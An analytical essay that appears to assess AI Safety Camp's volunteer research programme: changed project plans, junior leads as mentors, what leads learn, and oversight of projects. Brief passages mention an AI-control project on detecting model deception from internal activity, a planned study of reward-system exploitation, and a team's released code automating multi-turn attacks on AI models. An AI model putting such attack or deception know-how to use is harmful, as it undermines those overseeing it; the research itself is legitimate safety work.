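In 2025, several other teams delivered something quite different from the plans that volunteers had read the previous autumn.

| Lead | People listed | Plan in autumn 2024 | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sohaib Imran | 5 | Train models on descriptions of flawed reward systems and see whether they exploit the flaws more | A measure of how consistently existing models update their beliefs |
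| Lukasz Bartoszcze | 7 | Study how the safety of models varies between languages | An overview of representation engineering, with an agenda for research |
| Lovkush Agarwal | 6 | Adapt an automated research system to AI safety | Study of the system, then three small sub-projects |
| Remmelt Ellen | 5 | Prove mathematically that nobody could contain artificial general intelligence | A first exploration of what determines the resources needed for control |
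| Egg Syntax | 6 | Test whether language models can do science in invented worlds | That test, in which leading models succeeded but not reliably |

Imran had been a member of Kralisch's team in 2023. His new question was whether a model's probabilities follow Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs given new evidence. If a model assigns equal probability to two explanations, and is then given evidence it rates as three times as likely under the first, it should give the first a probability of 75%. The team tested five families of models and found that larger and more capable ones were more consistent with the theorem. Imran may have switched because his original plan required training models, while the new one only required testing existing ones, which is much easier for volunteers with little money for computing.

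Bartoszcze changed his project early. His plan included representation engineering, a method of finding and editing the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. By 26 February, about six weeks into the camp, he had published a post about the method's problems. The team's final summary doesn't mention languages. A literature-based overview is easier to divide among seven people than a new theory of multilingual safety, so the change may have been sensible, but it left members with a different project from the one they had chosen.

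Agarwal's team of six first learned how the system worked, then split into groups of about two to work on testing, controlling and steering models. This let members choose after they had learned more, but it took up part of the camp before anyone had a project of their own.

Egg Syntax changed the least. On 16 January 2025, as the camp was starting, eggsyntax and ncase published *Numberwang* (2025), a small pilot in which language models had to discover a hidden rule about lists of whole numbers, and asked readers for comments. The team therefore began with a working, simpler version of its experiment and outside criticism of it. A lead who does this finds out whether the basic idea works before asking five people to spend their evenings on it.

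Shivam Raval's team of four used a workshop deadline to narrow its plan. The team was interested in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they may be working against their users. Experiments in this area need a lot of software, so the team began by asking only whether a simple classifier reading a model's internal activity could detect deception. It spent about a month and a half on this and submitted the result to the workshop in mid-February. That left two months for further experiments, and the team had a result to show even if those failed.

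When applications for 2025 opened, two of the projects on stopping or pausing AI had no lead. The project on limiting computing power for AI eventually listed seven people. The Stop AI campaign listed two, Finn van der Velde and Sam Kirchner. The campaign originally planned to get a million people a week to watch short videos by experts, celebrities and ordinary workers. Van der Velde and Kirchner made short videos and posts, but they also handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months, and said they talked to thousands of people. Two committed people can do this without a production team, but it reaches far fewer people than the campaign had planned.

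These cases leave out the projects that went worst. At least four projects that the organisers advertised for 2025, including one on measuring flattery by AI models, are missing from the list of results. Some may never have started, and others may have finished without sending in a summary.

For AISC11, Jonathan Kallay told applicants from the start that the plan would change. He proposed scorecards that consumers could use to pressure AI companies, but wrote that the participants would negotiate the actual plan among themselves. Telling volunteers this early is fairer than surprising them with a change in February. But the negotiation takes some of the camp's few hours, and if the members disagree, Kallay still has to decide.

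### Presenting unfinished work

The camp ends with presentations. In 2023, every team presented at a final online weekend, and in 2024 the presentations took place from 25 to 28 April. A presentation gives members a deadline, but a team can present work that is far from finished.

Linsefors's own team did so in 2023. She and four members were reviewing the neuroscience of human values, hoping this would help people build AI systems that share those values or at least care about humans. Linsefors was an experienced organiser who knew the format very well. The team divided the subject into eight levels, from chemical transmitters and single neurons up to social behaviour. At the end of the camp, it still had papers to read and results to combine, and it expected to finish the report within a few months.

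A team can easily divide the reading, with one member studying neurons and another studying decisions, but combining eight levels into one account of human values is much harder. Someone has to decide which findings at one level matter for the others, and when to stop reading. With five people and eight levels, the team had little time for either decision. A lead who knew which levels to drop could have cut half of them in the first month.

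Mateusz Bagiński finished a smaller part of the project, a long post on the difference between wanting something and liking it. The post came out on 30 August 2023, about a month later than the team had planned. LessWrong's list of AI Safety Camp posts doesn't include the full review, though the team may have published it elsewhere. A member responsible for one narrow question seems to have had a much better chance of finishing than the group had with eight questions.

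Karl von Wendt's team narrowed its subject in time. It collected possible ways people could lose control of AI and published a map of them in April 2023, which readers would still have had if the team had then run out of time. It then chose two of these ways and wrote a detailed story about each, published in June.

Many teams plan to carry on after the presentations. The organisers advise people not to promise this at the start, and to continue only if they work well together. Demski, Hsia and Roman Malov were still meeting regularly when their team wrote its summary. After the three months its volunteers had promised, Mizumoto's team had not finished its human judgements or the virtuous AI system that the project was named after. It planned to complete the annotation, train a first prototype and write at least three papers with those volunteers.

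## Whether junior leads add mentorship capacity

Benjamin Kolb was a team member in 2023 and led four other people in 2025. AISC did not have to find an established researcher to supervise those four. If this happens often, the programme can grow by turning its own members into leads, without being limited by how many senior researchers have time to mentor.

### Linsefors's argument

In early 2024, Linsefors replied to a critic who suspected that AISC used mentors' time inefficiently. She said she would recommend MATS to anyone who could get in, but thought it could not grow very far because it drew its mentors from a small pool of well-known people. She wrote that after MATS had chosen its mentors and participants, dozens of other people could mentor and would be happy to, and hundreds were still worth mentoring.

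She raised the obvious objection herself: how could inexperienced mentors leading inexperienced participants possibly go well? Her answer has four premises.

- Established mentors are scarce, so a programme that relies on them has to stay small.
- Many people unknown to the field can direct a project, and will do so in exchange for extra hands.
- Directing your own project is much easier than mentoring people in general.
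- A written plan, and the work the lead does alongside the team, make up for much of the lead's inexperience.

She gave little evidence for these premises beyond her experience as an organiser. She reported that leads had been very happy with the deal so far, and that some AISC participants later got into MATS. She took the latter as a sign that AISC was helping people MATS did not yet recognise. A participant in the 2022 edition, when mentors still proposed the problems, supported the first premise, saying that mentoring capacity was the only limit on the programme's size.

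"Mentorship capacity" can mean places on projects, hours of guidance or expert judgement, and a programme can add one without adding the others. Fifty projects with absent leads would add places but hardly any guidance. A lead who spends every evening with the team adds many hours of guidance, but may be no better than the members at judging whether the project is worth doing.

### Places on projects

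Places are the easiest kind of capacity to count. If the 130 participants of the 2024 edition included its 26 leads, the leads created 104 places for other people. With the later total of 159 participants, the number would be 133. Two organisers ran that edition, so there were more than fifty places per organiser, not counting the leads.

Many more people apply for such places than get them. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and it made about 120 offers (MATS, 2026). SPAR, a part-time remote programme that pairs aspiring researchers with mentors, received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, expected to accept well over 500. It thought many of the extra applications were weaker, but that the number of good ones had also risen.

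Linsefors's claim that hundreds of these people are worth mentoring looks right. In the same analysis, MATS found that the information in applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of participants. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in, but not how well they did afterwards. MATS had later performance data only for people it admitted, so applications may still be a good way to rule out the weakest candidates. Near the cut-off, though, MATS is probably turning away many people as good as some of those it accepts.

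A programme may not need junior leads to add capacity. For spring 2026, SPAR offered more than 130 projects, almost five times as many as AISC's 27 public ones and about 50% more than SPAR had offered the previous autumn. Kairos, which runs SPAR, had only three employees in January 2026 and ran other programmes as well. SPAR is a closer comparison to AISC than MATS is, because both SPAR and AISC are remote and part-time.

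SPAR has more money than AISC. One SPAR project can apply for up to $30,000 for computing and other research expenses, while Ellen's minimum for the whole twelfth edition of AISC was $20,000. The low cost of AISC's places may be a better argument for them than their number.

### Who is able to direct a project

SPAR's rules give Linsefors's second premise some support. SPAR typically looks for mentors with as much research experience as a late PhD student or someone who has been through MATS. Few people at that stage are well known, so SPAR, the largest of these programmes, also relies on mentors who are not established researchers.

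SPAR's bar is still higher than AISC's, which a student one year into a PhD can meet. SPAR also expects junior graduate students to stay close to their existing research, and it accepts undergraduates as mentors only in exceptional circumstances. An AISC lead can take on a project in a new area if the organisers like the plan. Kairos has grown so fast that it now intends to hire research managers to support SPAR's newer or less experienced mentors, so it apparently doesn't think good selection is enough.

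Many of the willing mentors Linsefors had in mind have applied to MATS. For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS received applications from 87 would-be mentors, who asked for 223 participants in total when it expected to have 80. It accepted 38 of the mentors, so roughly fifty got no participants, which is close to Linsefors's "dozens". The number of mentor applicants rose to 115 for summer 2025.

It is harder to tell whether the rejected applicants would have been good mentors. Twelve advisers, mostly researchers and grantmakers, scored the applicants out of ten. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least seven, and took some between five and seven to keep a range of research topics. But it chose these cut-offs partly to fit the number of places it had. Some of the fifty must have been rejected for lack of places and others because the advisers rated them poorly, and MATS did not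 publish the scores that would show how many were in each group.

### Whether mentors are still scarce

In its report on the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS called mentor time its limiting constraint, although it was also short of money and could not admit as many participants as its mentors wanted. The programme had about 20 mentors for 63 participants, while MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists 100 mentors for 120 participants. Some of these 100 mentors belong to research groups at organisations such as Anthropic and probably share participants, so the figures don't mean that almost every participant had their own mentor. Still, the number of mentors grew about fivefold while participants roughly doubled. MATS, at least, no longer seems short of people willing to mentor.

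However, when MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, it concluded that a lack of senior people able to supervise was a major bottleneck for technical organisations. Each senior researcher could guide only a limited number of juniors before quality suffered, so organisations hired people who needed almost no supervision, even when they had money for more staff. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, based on conversations with more than ten hiring managers, also found that the main difficulty was finding people who could lead work independently.

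These are impressions from small groups, and MATS and BlueDot both train people for the field, so they benefit if others believe it lacks talent. But they are probably right about employers, and this is compatible with the queue of would-be mentors at MATS. A MATS mentor takes someone on for a few months while MATS handles the housing, the office and much of the administration, whereas an employer has to supervise a junior researcher for years. Plenty of people might be willing to mentor at MATS but not to supervise a junior employee.

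An AISC lead's commitment is much more like a MATS mentor's than an employer's. Adding junior leads can therefore give more people a first project, but it does little for someone who has finished one and needs a supervised job. It may also increase the number of people looking for such jobs.

In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation, which runs a centre for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, argued that the field's tightest constraint was a shortage of generalists, including people who can manage programmes and other people, rather than anything in research. They expected research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year and saw smaller returns from additional researchers, especially outside the top 10%. They were announcing a programme to train generalists, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. If they are right, AISC's places on projects are worth less than they were in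 2024. There are also only about a hundred of them, roughly 5% of the number the fellowships offer.

### Ten hours from a lead or one from a mentor

Suppose a junior lead gives 10 hours a week for 12 weeks to a team with four other members. That makes 120 hours, or at most 30 hours of guidance per member if the lead divides the time equally. A senior mentor who gives the same team one hour a week supplies 12 hours, or 3 per member. The team would get as much from the lead as from the mentor if an hour with the lead were worth a tenth as much as an hour with the mentor.

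Most doctoral students could probably manage that with people new to their subject. But the lead can't spend all ten hours guiding the team, because AISC also requires leads to do part of the research.

| Hours a week the lead spends on guidance | Hours per member over 12 weeks | What the lead's hour must be worth, compared with the mentor's |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 10% |
| 5 | 15 | 20% |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 40% |
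| 1 | 3 | 100% |

If Abram Demski's talks and individual meetings each lasted an hour, he would be in the second row. A lead who mostly works alone and sees the team at a weekly meeting is in the last row, and has to be as good as the senior mentor. The table slightly underrates leads, since members can also learn by doing research alongside them.

One hour a week for a whole team is not much mentoring, either. In winter 2023–24, the median MATS participant's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them. Over the main research phase of just under ten weeks, that comes to about 19 hours with a more experienced researcher, compared with the 15 hours in the table's second row. The AISC member gets more guidance in proportion to the work, since 15 hours is an eighth of the 120 hours a member works at ten hours a week, while two hours is a twentieth of a full-time week.

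Guiding a team also takes time the lead could have spent on research. A lead who guides the team for five hours a week gives up 60 hours over the 12 weeks, while the four members contribute 480 hours between them. The project adds to the total research done if an hour of a member's work produces more than an eighth of what an hour of the lead's would have. A member of Jeremy Gillen's 2023 team recalled that they were beginners and spent a lot of their time learning about the topic. If members spend three quarters of their hours learning, the remaining 120 have to be more than half as productive as the lead's. That is much harder for beginners, although helping them learn is also one of AISC's aims.

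The research a lead gives up also matters when comparing the lead with a senior mentor. Suppose an hour of the lead's time produces a fifth as much guidance, and a fifth as much research, as an hour of the mentor's. Then 60 hours from the lead give the team as much guidance as 12 from the mentor, and the field loses the same amount of research, so using the lead has no advantage. The lead becomes a better choice if their guidance compares better with the mentor's than their research does, or if they would not have spent those hours on research anyway.

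Most of the added mentorship capacity probably comes from leads' spare hours. When MATS asked its mentors about taking one more participant, 95% said they would have to give up progress on their own projects, but a lead who fits AISC into evenings and weekends may give up little research. AISC's organisers do not seem to have published leads' answers to the same question.

### What busy mentors added

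AISC's older editions offer some evidence on how much a mentor with little time helps. In his 2022 interviews, Charlie Steiner was surprised by how little participants had valued the mentoring, which he judged "Not pointless, but not crucial." Most mentors did not put in a lot of hours, so their teams made their own decisions and the mentors gave occasional advice and comments on the final report.

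He did not say how many people he had interviewed. Poor matching may explain part of the result, because even a senior mentor will not seem very useful if they know little about a team's subject. Ellen recalled that in many of the early editions, the organisers had found a fitting mentor for at most a few teams. The others got a list of willing mentors whom they could contact after choosing a topic.

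Steiner had not spoken to anyone from the 2022 edition, which Ellen described in his reply while it was still running. About three mentors were a little negative about having mentored a team, and three others were somewhat to very positive. At least half of the teams ended up exploring a different angle from the one their mentors had planned. Ellen took this as a sign that closer supervision would do little to make projects fit the camp's fixed length. It might also mean that the mentors had little control over the work, or that the teams had found something better to do.

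The only evidence for this is an organiser's report, made halfway through the edition, of whether about six people liked mentoring. It includes almost nothing about what their teams gained. Ellen said about two participants seemed likely to keep working with their mentors afterwards. A junior lead can also keep working with a team member, but usually can't connect that person to an established researcher.

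MATS participants thought more highly of their mentors. In winter 2023–24, they rated the mentoring 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38% called it the most valuable part of the programme. They had applied to work with particular mentors, who then spent hours with them every week. Mentoring may be worth very little until the mentor has spent enough time to understand the project. If so, AISC lost little by replacing busy mentors with leads who must put in ten hours a week, but a lead would still be a poor substitute for a senior mentor who has the time.

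Ellen himself guessed that the mentors' involvement was somewhat more likely than not to increase the total amount of research, compared with just giving a team quick feedback on its proposal and draft. He also thought their involvement would make important new approaches less likely, which is a reason to want some projects without senior mentors even if mentors are easy to find.

### Expert judgement

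Linsefors has a good argument that directing a project is easier than general mentoring. A lead needs to know one question well, but doesn't have to give career advice or advise on projects outside their own field. The lead does have to choose the question, fit it into three months and decide what to do when it turns out to be the wrong one. In its account of the 23 interviews, MATS called this ability "research taste" and described it as perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to develop. MATS participants can rely on a mentor's taste while developing their own, whereas an AISC lead needs it from the start, and the whole team depends on it.

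The written plan helps with this at first because others have commented on it, but it helps less once a team abandons it. The lead also works on the project, but that extra effort doesn't make up for knowledge the lead may lack.

Extra hours cannot always make up for missing expertise either. Suppose a senior mentor has an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw in an hour's discussion, and a junior lead has a 5% chance. If each hour were an independent attempt, the lead would reach even odds after 14 hours. But a lead who misses the flaw in the first week because they have never heard of the relevant result will probably still miss it in the twelfth.

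Much of the weekly guidance doesn't need such expertise, though. In winter 2023–24, MATS had staff research managers meet participants to ask how their projects were going and what was holding them up. Ethan Perez, the first mentor to try this, said that the notes from these meetings gave him "almost all of the value" of his own individual check-ins. Other mentors were less enthusiastic. The median mentor thought the managers had saved them only four productive hours, while the median for participants was ten. An AISC lead or coordinator can do the same job, but the MATS managers could take difficult questions to an expert.

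AISC could get some of that expertise without many senior mentors. Two hours of an expert's time for each of the 27 projects in AISC11 would have totaled 54 hours, slightly less than mentors spend on three typical MATS participants. One of the two hours would be most useful around February, when a team may be changing its plan.

Junior leads also can't easily supply a reference that employers trust. The hiring managers MATS interviewed relied most on their own experience of working with a candidate or on recommendations from colleagues with established reputations. They gave little weight to ordinary academic recommendations, because every professor praises their students. An unknown lead's praise will probably count for even less, even if the lead knows the person well after three months. In AISC's early days, the organisers considered evaluating participants and recommending some to senior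 researchers. According to Ellen, they decided against it because people might feel watched and start competing.

### Coding agents and extra hands

Linsefors's deal also depends on leads wanting help, and AI agents that write code may make that help less valuable. Employers told MATS that they expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. A lead who can give routine experiments to an agent has less reason to recruit four volunteers and spend five hours a week guiding them. This should matter less to projects that need volunteers for other work, such as judging moral dilemmas or contacting campaign groups.

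Agents may also make a lead's inexperience a bigger problem. The same employers said that senior engineers noticed when an agent had designed code badly, while juniors often accepted the code and somebody had to rewrite it later. Four volunteers on an AISC team can produce far more code with agents than before, and the only person responsible for checking it may also be a junior.

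## What leads learn about managing research

A lead whose project produces little may still learn to run the next team better. The organisers partly count on this when they describe AISC as learning by doing. If they are right, some of the programme's value appears years later in other organisations and can't be measured by counting papers. How much leads learn depends on which parts of the job they practise and whether they find out what they did badly.

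### Which parts of the job a camp exercises

*Evaluating and supporting leadership, management, and mentoring* (McIntosh and Antes, 2025) divides the work of running a research team into three roles. A leader decides what to study and why, finds the resources, and builds a team whose members feel respected. A manager oversees the daily work so that people do it on time and properly. A mentor helps individuals learn research skills and build careers. One person can fill all three roles, as the head of a university laboratory often does. McIntosh and Antes wrote mainly with these laboratory heads in mind.

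AISC leads get the most practice at management. They run the weekly meeting, set milestones, divide the work and settle who gets credit. They get less practice at leadership, since they choose the aim but seldom have money to raise or spend. They get the least at mentoring, because three months is long enough to teach someone how to run an experiment but too short to see a career develop. They get no practice at some of the hardest parts of a paid manager's job, such as setting salaries or deciding whether to renew a contract.

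They may not learn much about motivating people either. McIntosh and Antes warn that many lab heads wrongly expect everyone to be motivated mainly by the process of discovery. An AISC lead could keep that belief for the whole camp, because the volunteers applied to work on a question they already liked.

The skill also has smaller parts, and a lead practices some far more than others. The table is for a hypothetical team of a lead and four other members who work for fourteen weeks.

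| Part of the skill | Practice in one edition | How the lead finds out about a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Framing a question | One plan, and perhaps one change of course | Organisers and former leads comment on the plan |
| Choosing people | One round of interviews | Some members do little, but the lead never sees how the rejected applicants would have done |
| Delegating | About 56 tasks, at one per member per week | The work comes back late, wrong or not at all |
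| Giving feedback | Most weeks | The next draft is no better |
| Stopping a failing line of work | Once or twice, if at all | Rarely, because nobody continues the abandoned version |

Delegating should therefore be what a camp teaches best, but the camp is short and the organisers expect leads to take over jobs that others fail to do. McIntosh and Antes describe a common dilemma for heads of laboratories: letting someone fail may teach them something but can delay the project. A lead who lets a member struggle for two weeks has used up a seventh of the camp. Many leads will probably do the task themselves, which saves the project but gives them less practice at delegating.

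Leads find it harder to learn when to abandon a plan. When Jeremy Gillen's 2023 team switched from designing algorithms to examining the theory behind them, Gillen had to judge whether the new question was better without knowing what the original plan would have produced. A lead would need to make many such decisions, or watch others make them, before seeing a pattern.

### Who gives a lead feedback

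McIntosh and Antes treat leadership, management and mentoring as skills learned through training and practice. They recommend that lab heads reflect on their own work and get feedback from their superiors and their teams, because each will notice things the others miss. Without feedback, a lead can keep repeating a mistake and become more confident in it.

AI Safety Camp called individual feedback on project plans an important part of the programme, but leads get it in October, before they have chosen a team. The feedback can improve a lead's research question, though it comes too early to show whether the lead interrupts people in meetings or gives them vague tasks. Leads can still ask an organiser for advice in February if they notice such a problem themselves.

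Most of the feedback a lead gets has to come from the team. Members know when the lead's instructions are confusing, but they may not say so if they hope for co-authorship or a reference. A newcomer may also think the confusion is their own fault. A bored member can attend less often, and the lead may assume they are busy.

Members may find it easier to criticise the research than the way the lead manages it. Just before the 2023 camp, Paul Bricman had tried to train a language model to reason better by rewarding it for winning debates against itself. His three team members helped him examine the idea, and according to AI Safety Camp they uncovered fundamental problems with it. This was good feedback on how he had framed the question, but not on how well he had divided up the work.

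Leads can also compare what happened with their written plan and see, for example, that a task took six weeks instead of the planned two. But someone who has run only one team can't easily tell whether the cause was a bad decision or bad luck. A research manager who supports several teams has more to compare. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* (2026), by someone who had managed six research groups on a programme called MARS, argues that three months with five groups shows a manager mistakes and working styles that a researcher would need more than a year to see. The writer openly aimed to highlight the job's advantages rather than make a fair comparison. However, a research manager mostly watches mentors make decisions, while a lead makes them.

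Some programmes give new mentors more help. *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months*, by a research manager who apparently works at MATS, recommends mentoring for Algoverse's AI research programme as the best way to try out research management. Algoverse trains its mentors at the start, gives them a detailed guide and checks in with them every week. It also has separate technical experts, so the mentors can concentrate on managing people and projects. The writer had led an AISC project too and called it useful, but listed it lower, among experiences such as teaching on courses and managing an intern. This is one person's ranking, and Algoverse's duties closely match the job. Still, AISC could copy the weekly check-in, perhaps by pairing leads with each other.

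### What former leads did next

Robert Kralisch led a team in 2023 and now judges other people's research plans as an organiser. AI Safety Camp says he also mentors junior researchers informally. He is the clearest case of a lead who went on to guide others' research, but he does not seem to have published an account of what leading a team taught him.

In comments on AI Safety Camp's fundraising page, other leads did describe what they gained. Karl von Wendt wrote that he was a participant in 2022 and a team lead in 2023, and that he learned a tremendous amount in both roles about AI safety, AI technology and outreach. He didn't mention managing his five team members. Nell Watson, another repeat lead, wrote about support and useful connections.

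Tristan Williams was pleased to have turned an idea into a real project, and doubted that SPAR would have accepted someone with so little experience. Two of Williams's team members went from being interested in AI safety to focusing on it, and at least one said the project was a significant part of the reason. This suggests that Williams ran a worthwhile team, but it doesn't show whether Williams got better at running one between January and April.

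Chris Leong, who took part in 2020 and later returned to lead a project on AI systems that give wise advice, gave the most detailed account. The team found useful reading and suggested ideas that Leong would never have considered. Leong also decided to put more effort into building a research field around the topic, instead of only making progress on it alone. The weekly meetings helped too, because Leong did work for them that would otherwise have waited until the next day.

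None of the four described learning to delegate, give feedback or choose better people, so their praise is only weak evidence that they learned to manage. The omission is also weak evidence that they didn't, because they were writing short comments to encourage donors and nobody had asked them about management.

Other members who later became leads include Benjamin Kolb, Sohaib Imran and Kuil Schoneveld. Orpheus Lummis took part in 2024 and planned to lead in 2025. Such moves are hard to count from the published lists. The list for the tenth edition names everyone in each team, but the first person named is the lead only "as a general rule" (AI Safety Camp, 2025).

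AI Safety Camp also lists ten organisations that former participants founded, with at least 16 founders between them. It does not say which founders had led a project, and at least one organisation, AI Safety Support, is older than the current lead role. The AI Standards Lab grew out of a project in the current format, but its lead, Koen Holtman, already had experience with standards.

At least two people went from AISC to managing researchers. One is the writer who recommended Algoverse. The other is Avery Griffin, who applied to AISC in late 2021 and told MATS that this led to a grant, then research, a place at MATS and a job there as a research manager. Griffin applied before the current lead role existed, so this career is evidence about taking part in AISC rather than leading a project in its current form.

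### Why careers can't separate training from selection

Suppose a fifth of the people who apply to lead a project would manage researchers within a few years even if AISC did not exist. An edition with 27 leads would then include five or six future managers even if the leads learned nothing. If leading a project raised the share to 30%, there would be about eight. Five success stories would be consistent with either case, and even a complete count would not help much without knowing what the same people would have done without AISC.

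Many leads might well have gone on to run something even without the camp, since people who will revise a plan for weeks and then persuade strangers to work on it for free are already more likely than most to do so. Leads who enjoy the job are also the ones who come back, so the list of repeat leads leaves out people who found managing miserable. If a lead learns within three months that they dislike managing, that could be one of the more useful things a camp teaches, but it would look like a failure in any list of careers.

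A lead can also benefit without learning to manage. Leong thought leading a project might have helped win a place on the ERA Fellowship, a research programme, but said there was no way to know how much. Either the title of project lead alone or the improved research idea may have impressed the selectors.

For a rough comparison, the organisers could follow the strongest of the twelve research applicants whom Kralisch rejected for AISC11 and the weakest of the leads he accepted, who would have similar plans. The groups would be tiny, though, and some rejected applicants would lead projects elsewhere. A lottery among borderline applicants would be fairer but equally small, so the organisers would have to repeat it over many editions.

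Measuring the skill itself would be more informative. No one appears to have surveyed AISC leads or their teams about the leads' management skill. McIntosh and Antes found few measures of leadership or management made for academic research, but they list one questionnaire designed for science and suggest recording simple facts such as how often a team meets and how many people leave. An edition has around a hundred team members, and the organisers could ask them to rate their leads in February and again in April. Ratings might rise just because people had grown to like each other, but the February results would still give leads feedback in time to act on it.

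### What studies of other novices suggest

Graduate students who supervise undergraduates are probably the closest comparison to early-career AISC leads. *Ten simple rules for early-career researchers supervising short-term student projects* says such a project may be a researcher's first chance to supervise anyone, and warns that even keen students often need a lot of training before they can work independently. Some students are reluctant because their course requires the project, but AISC leads rarely have this problem.

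University research teams usually also have a professor. *Students as ecologists*, a guide to mentoring undergraduate researchers, recommends that the professor share supervision with a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher, partly because the junior mentor gains experience. It also advises the professor to check in regularly and discuss good mentoring with the junior mentor. AISC teams have people in the undergraduate's and graduate student's roles, but nobody in the professor's. Both works support the idea that practice helps, but they offer advice and do not measure how much a novice improves.

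The evidence on training is stronger. In 2010 and 2011, Pfund and colleagues ran a randomised trial of an eight-hour course for research mentors at 16 sites. Mentors discussed case studies on topics such as agreeing expectations and helping people become independent. Those who took the course reported significant improvements on a 26-item measure of mentoring skill. Institutions have since adapted the course widely, according to *Development and assessment of a Mentor Training Workshop Series and Certificate Program*.

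*A randomized controlled pilot study of the University of Minnesota mentoring excellence training academy* (Weber-Main, Shanedling and colleagues, 2019) tested a shorter version on 59 faculty members. Half took a 90-minute online module and five hours of workshops, and the others received two pages of tips. Everyone had mentored for at least a year and expected to continue for at least three more months. They rated their own knowledge and skills from 1 to 5.

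| Self-reported result | Trained mentors | Mentors with the tip sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in knowledge after the online module or tip sheet | 1.34 | 0.51 |
| Gain in skill after three months | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Had changed how they mentor after three months | 72% | 29% |

The difference in skill is large, about two thirds of a point on a five-point scale. But the participants knew which group they were in, and people who have just spent six hours on a course may want to believe it worked. Weber-Main and colleagues did not ask the people being mentored whether they noticed any change. The knowledge scores also rose by half a point among people who got only a sheet of tips, which suggests self-ratings go up easily.

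The control group is more relevant to AISC because its mentors kept mentoring for three months with almost no instruction, much as an AISC lead does. They rated their skills only 0.17 points higher at the end. First-time leads probably have more to learn from three months of practice than faculty who have been mentoring for years. Still, the small gain is a reason to doubt that practice alone accounts for most of what leads learn.

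The trained group's gains may not fully carry over to AISC. The faculty had paid jobs and worked with their mentees for longer than three months. The course was also about relationships with individuals, so it would not help a lead decide when to abandon an experiment. But the online module would suit a remote programme, and Weber-Main and colleagues said it was free for anyone to use. The full training would take 6.5 hours, less than a lead gives to AISC in a week.

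### Whether organisations need research managers

If leads do learn to manage, employers may want them. In *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (January 2026), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours reported that research management seemed to be a substantial bottleneck in technical AI safety. It relied mainly on Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, though it said other leaders had told it similar things. The essay recommending contract jobs for research managers also cited Kidd. MATS hires research managers itself, so these are partly reports from one employer about its own vacancies.

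Other evidence also suggests a shortage of research managers. In its late 2025 interviews, MATS also found growing demand for people who support research and manage projects across organisations. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) advertised for a research manager in 2026, and its *Open Position* describes the job as the main regular support for researchers who have no line manager. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well career review* adds that fast-growing organisations often struggle to find programme managers and senior managers. There is probably a shortage, but none of these sources measures its size.

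Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, reported that participants there thought research management helped them get 18% more done. If they were right, a manager with six participants would add slightly more than one participant's work. Filan considered it plausible but not obvious that people should take these estimates at face value.

It is less clear that leading an AISC project qualifies someone for such a job. MATS asks its research managers for research experience and finds project management skills very helpful, and a lead can offer some of both. For more senior jobs, 80,000 Hours was thinking of people who had managed and grown teams of at least 30, so three months leading four volunteers won't impress those employers much. People MATS interviewed said that even three-month fellowships are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only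 under close supervision. An AISC lead has to work without close supervision, but still needs a reference that employers trust.

Leads may not want the job either. 80,000 Hours said the shortage exists partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves, and AISC chooses its leads from people who arrive with their own research idea. The research manager who ranked Algoverse first did not enjoy doing research, and thought that enjoying helping others mattered most in the job. Many AISC leads are probably better suited to running their own small research team, where they could use what they learned about managing people and still choose the research question.

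## Who checks the leads, and how good the projects are

Once teams start in January, a lead can spend three months on a flawed experiment without anyone more experienced noticing. An organiser, adviser or team member might catch the flaw, as might a listener at the final presentation or a conference reviewer. But AISC does not appear to require any of them to examine a project while the team can still change it.

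### How much the organisers can check

In January 2024, Linsefors and Ellen were asking donors to fund the next edition. Their budget plan cost $58,000, of which $56,000 would pay two organisers for four months. They would do the minimum needed to get the programme started, and would not support teams continuously during the projects or have time to evaluate the edition afterwards. With only $28,000, they thought they might spend two and a half months getting the leads started and then leave the rest to the leads.

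Two people working 160 hours a month for four months have 1,280 hours. That is about 49 hours for each of the 26 projects in 2024, or 40 for each of the 32 that AI Safety Camp counted in the tenth edition. The same hours also have to cover fundraising, the website, calls with applicants, comments on plans and the final event. The organisers begin preparing in August and finish in April, so four months of paid time has to cover about nine months, and they probably use most of it before the teams exist.

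The organizers eventually raised about $103,000 for the tenth edition but planned to spend up to $64,000 of it on stipends, so they may have had no more paid time for the teams than the budget plan assumed.

AISC11 leads got the promised help with their plans before they had teams. The organisers do not appear to have promised regular meetings after the start. Meeting with each of his 19 research projects for an hour a month would have taken Kralisch only about 57 hours over three months, or a week and a half of full-time work. For the twelfth edition, Ellen planned to give each project up to $1,000 for tools and computing, which would make experiments easier but would not add anyone to check them.

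Linsefors wrote in early 2025 that the organisers were strictest about possible harm. But they judge it from the plan, and some decisions about harm come much later. Diogo Cruz's 2025 team built software that automated attacks on AI models over several turns of conversation, found these attacks more effective than single messages, and listed its code on GitHub. Both defenders and attackers can learn from such code. The decision about how much to release came at the end of the project, months after the organisers had approved the plan.

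The organisers also have little formal record of how anyone performed, because they decided early on not to evaluate participants. Avoiding competition is a good reason not to rank newcomers who are trying out research, but it is less convincing for leads, who have authority over other people. A private note from the organiser to each lead in February could warn them if their project was going wrong, without ranking anyone.

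Supervision also covers how people treat each other. In his 2022 reply to *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, Ellen imagined a case in which organisers served alcohol at a final party and failed to check on participants, and someone crossed another's boundaries. In an online programme, a lead can still treat a member badly in a call or a private message, where an organiser is even less likely to see it.

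### Team members and outside advisers

Team members see much more of the work than the organisers do, and they can correct their lead on the research. Paul Bricman's 2023 team, for example, found fundamental problems in his idea. But a team of newcomers may not recognise a bad experiment. The coordinator's checks help the lead keep track of the members but not the other way round, especially when the lead is also the coordinator.

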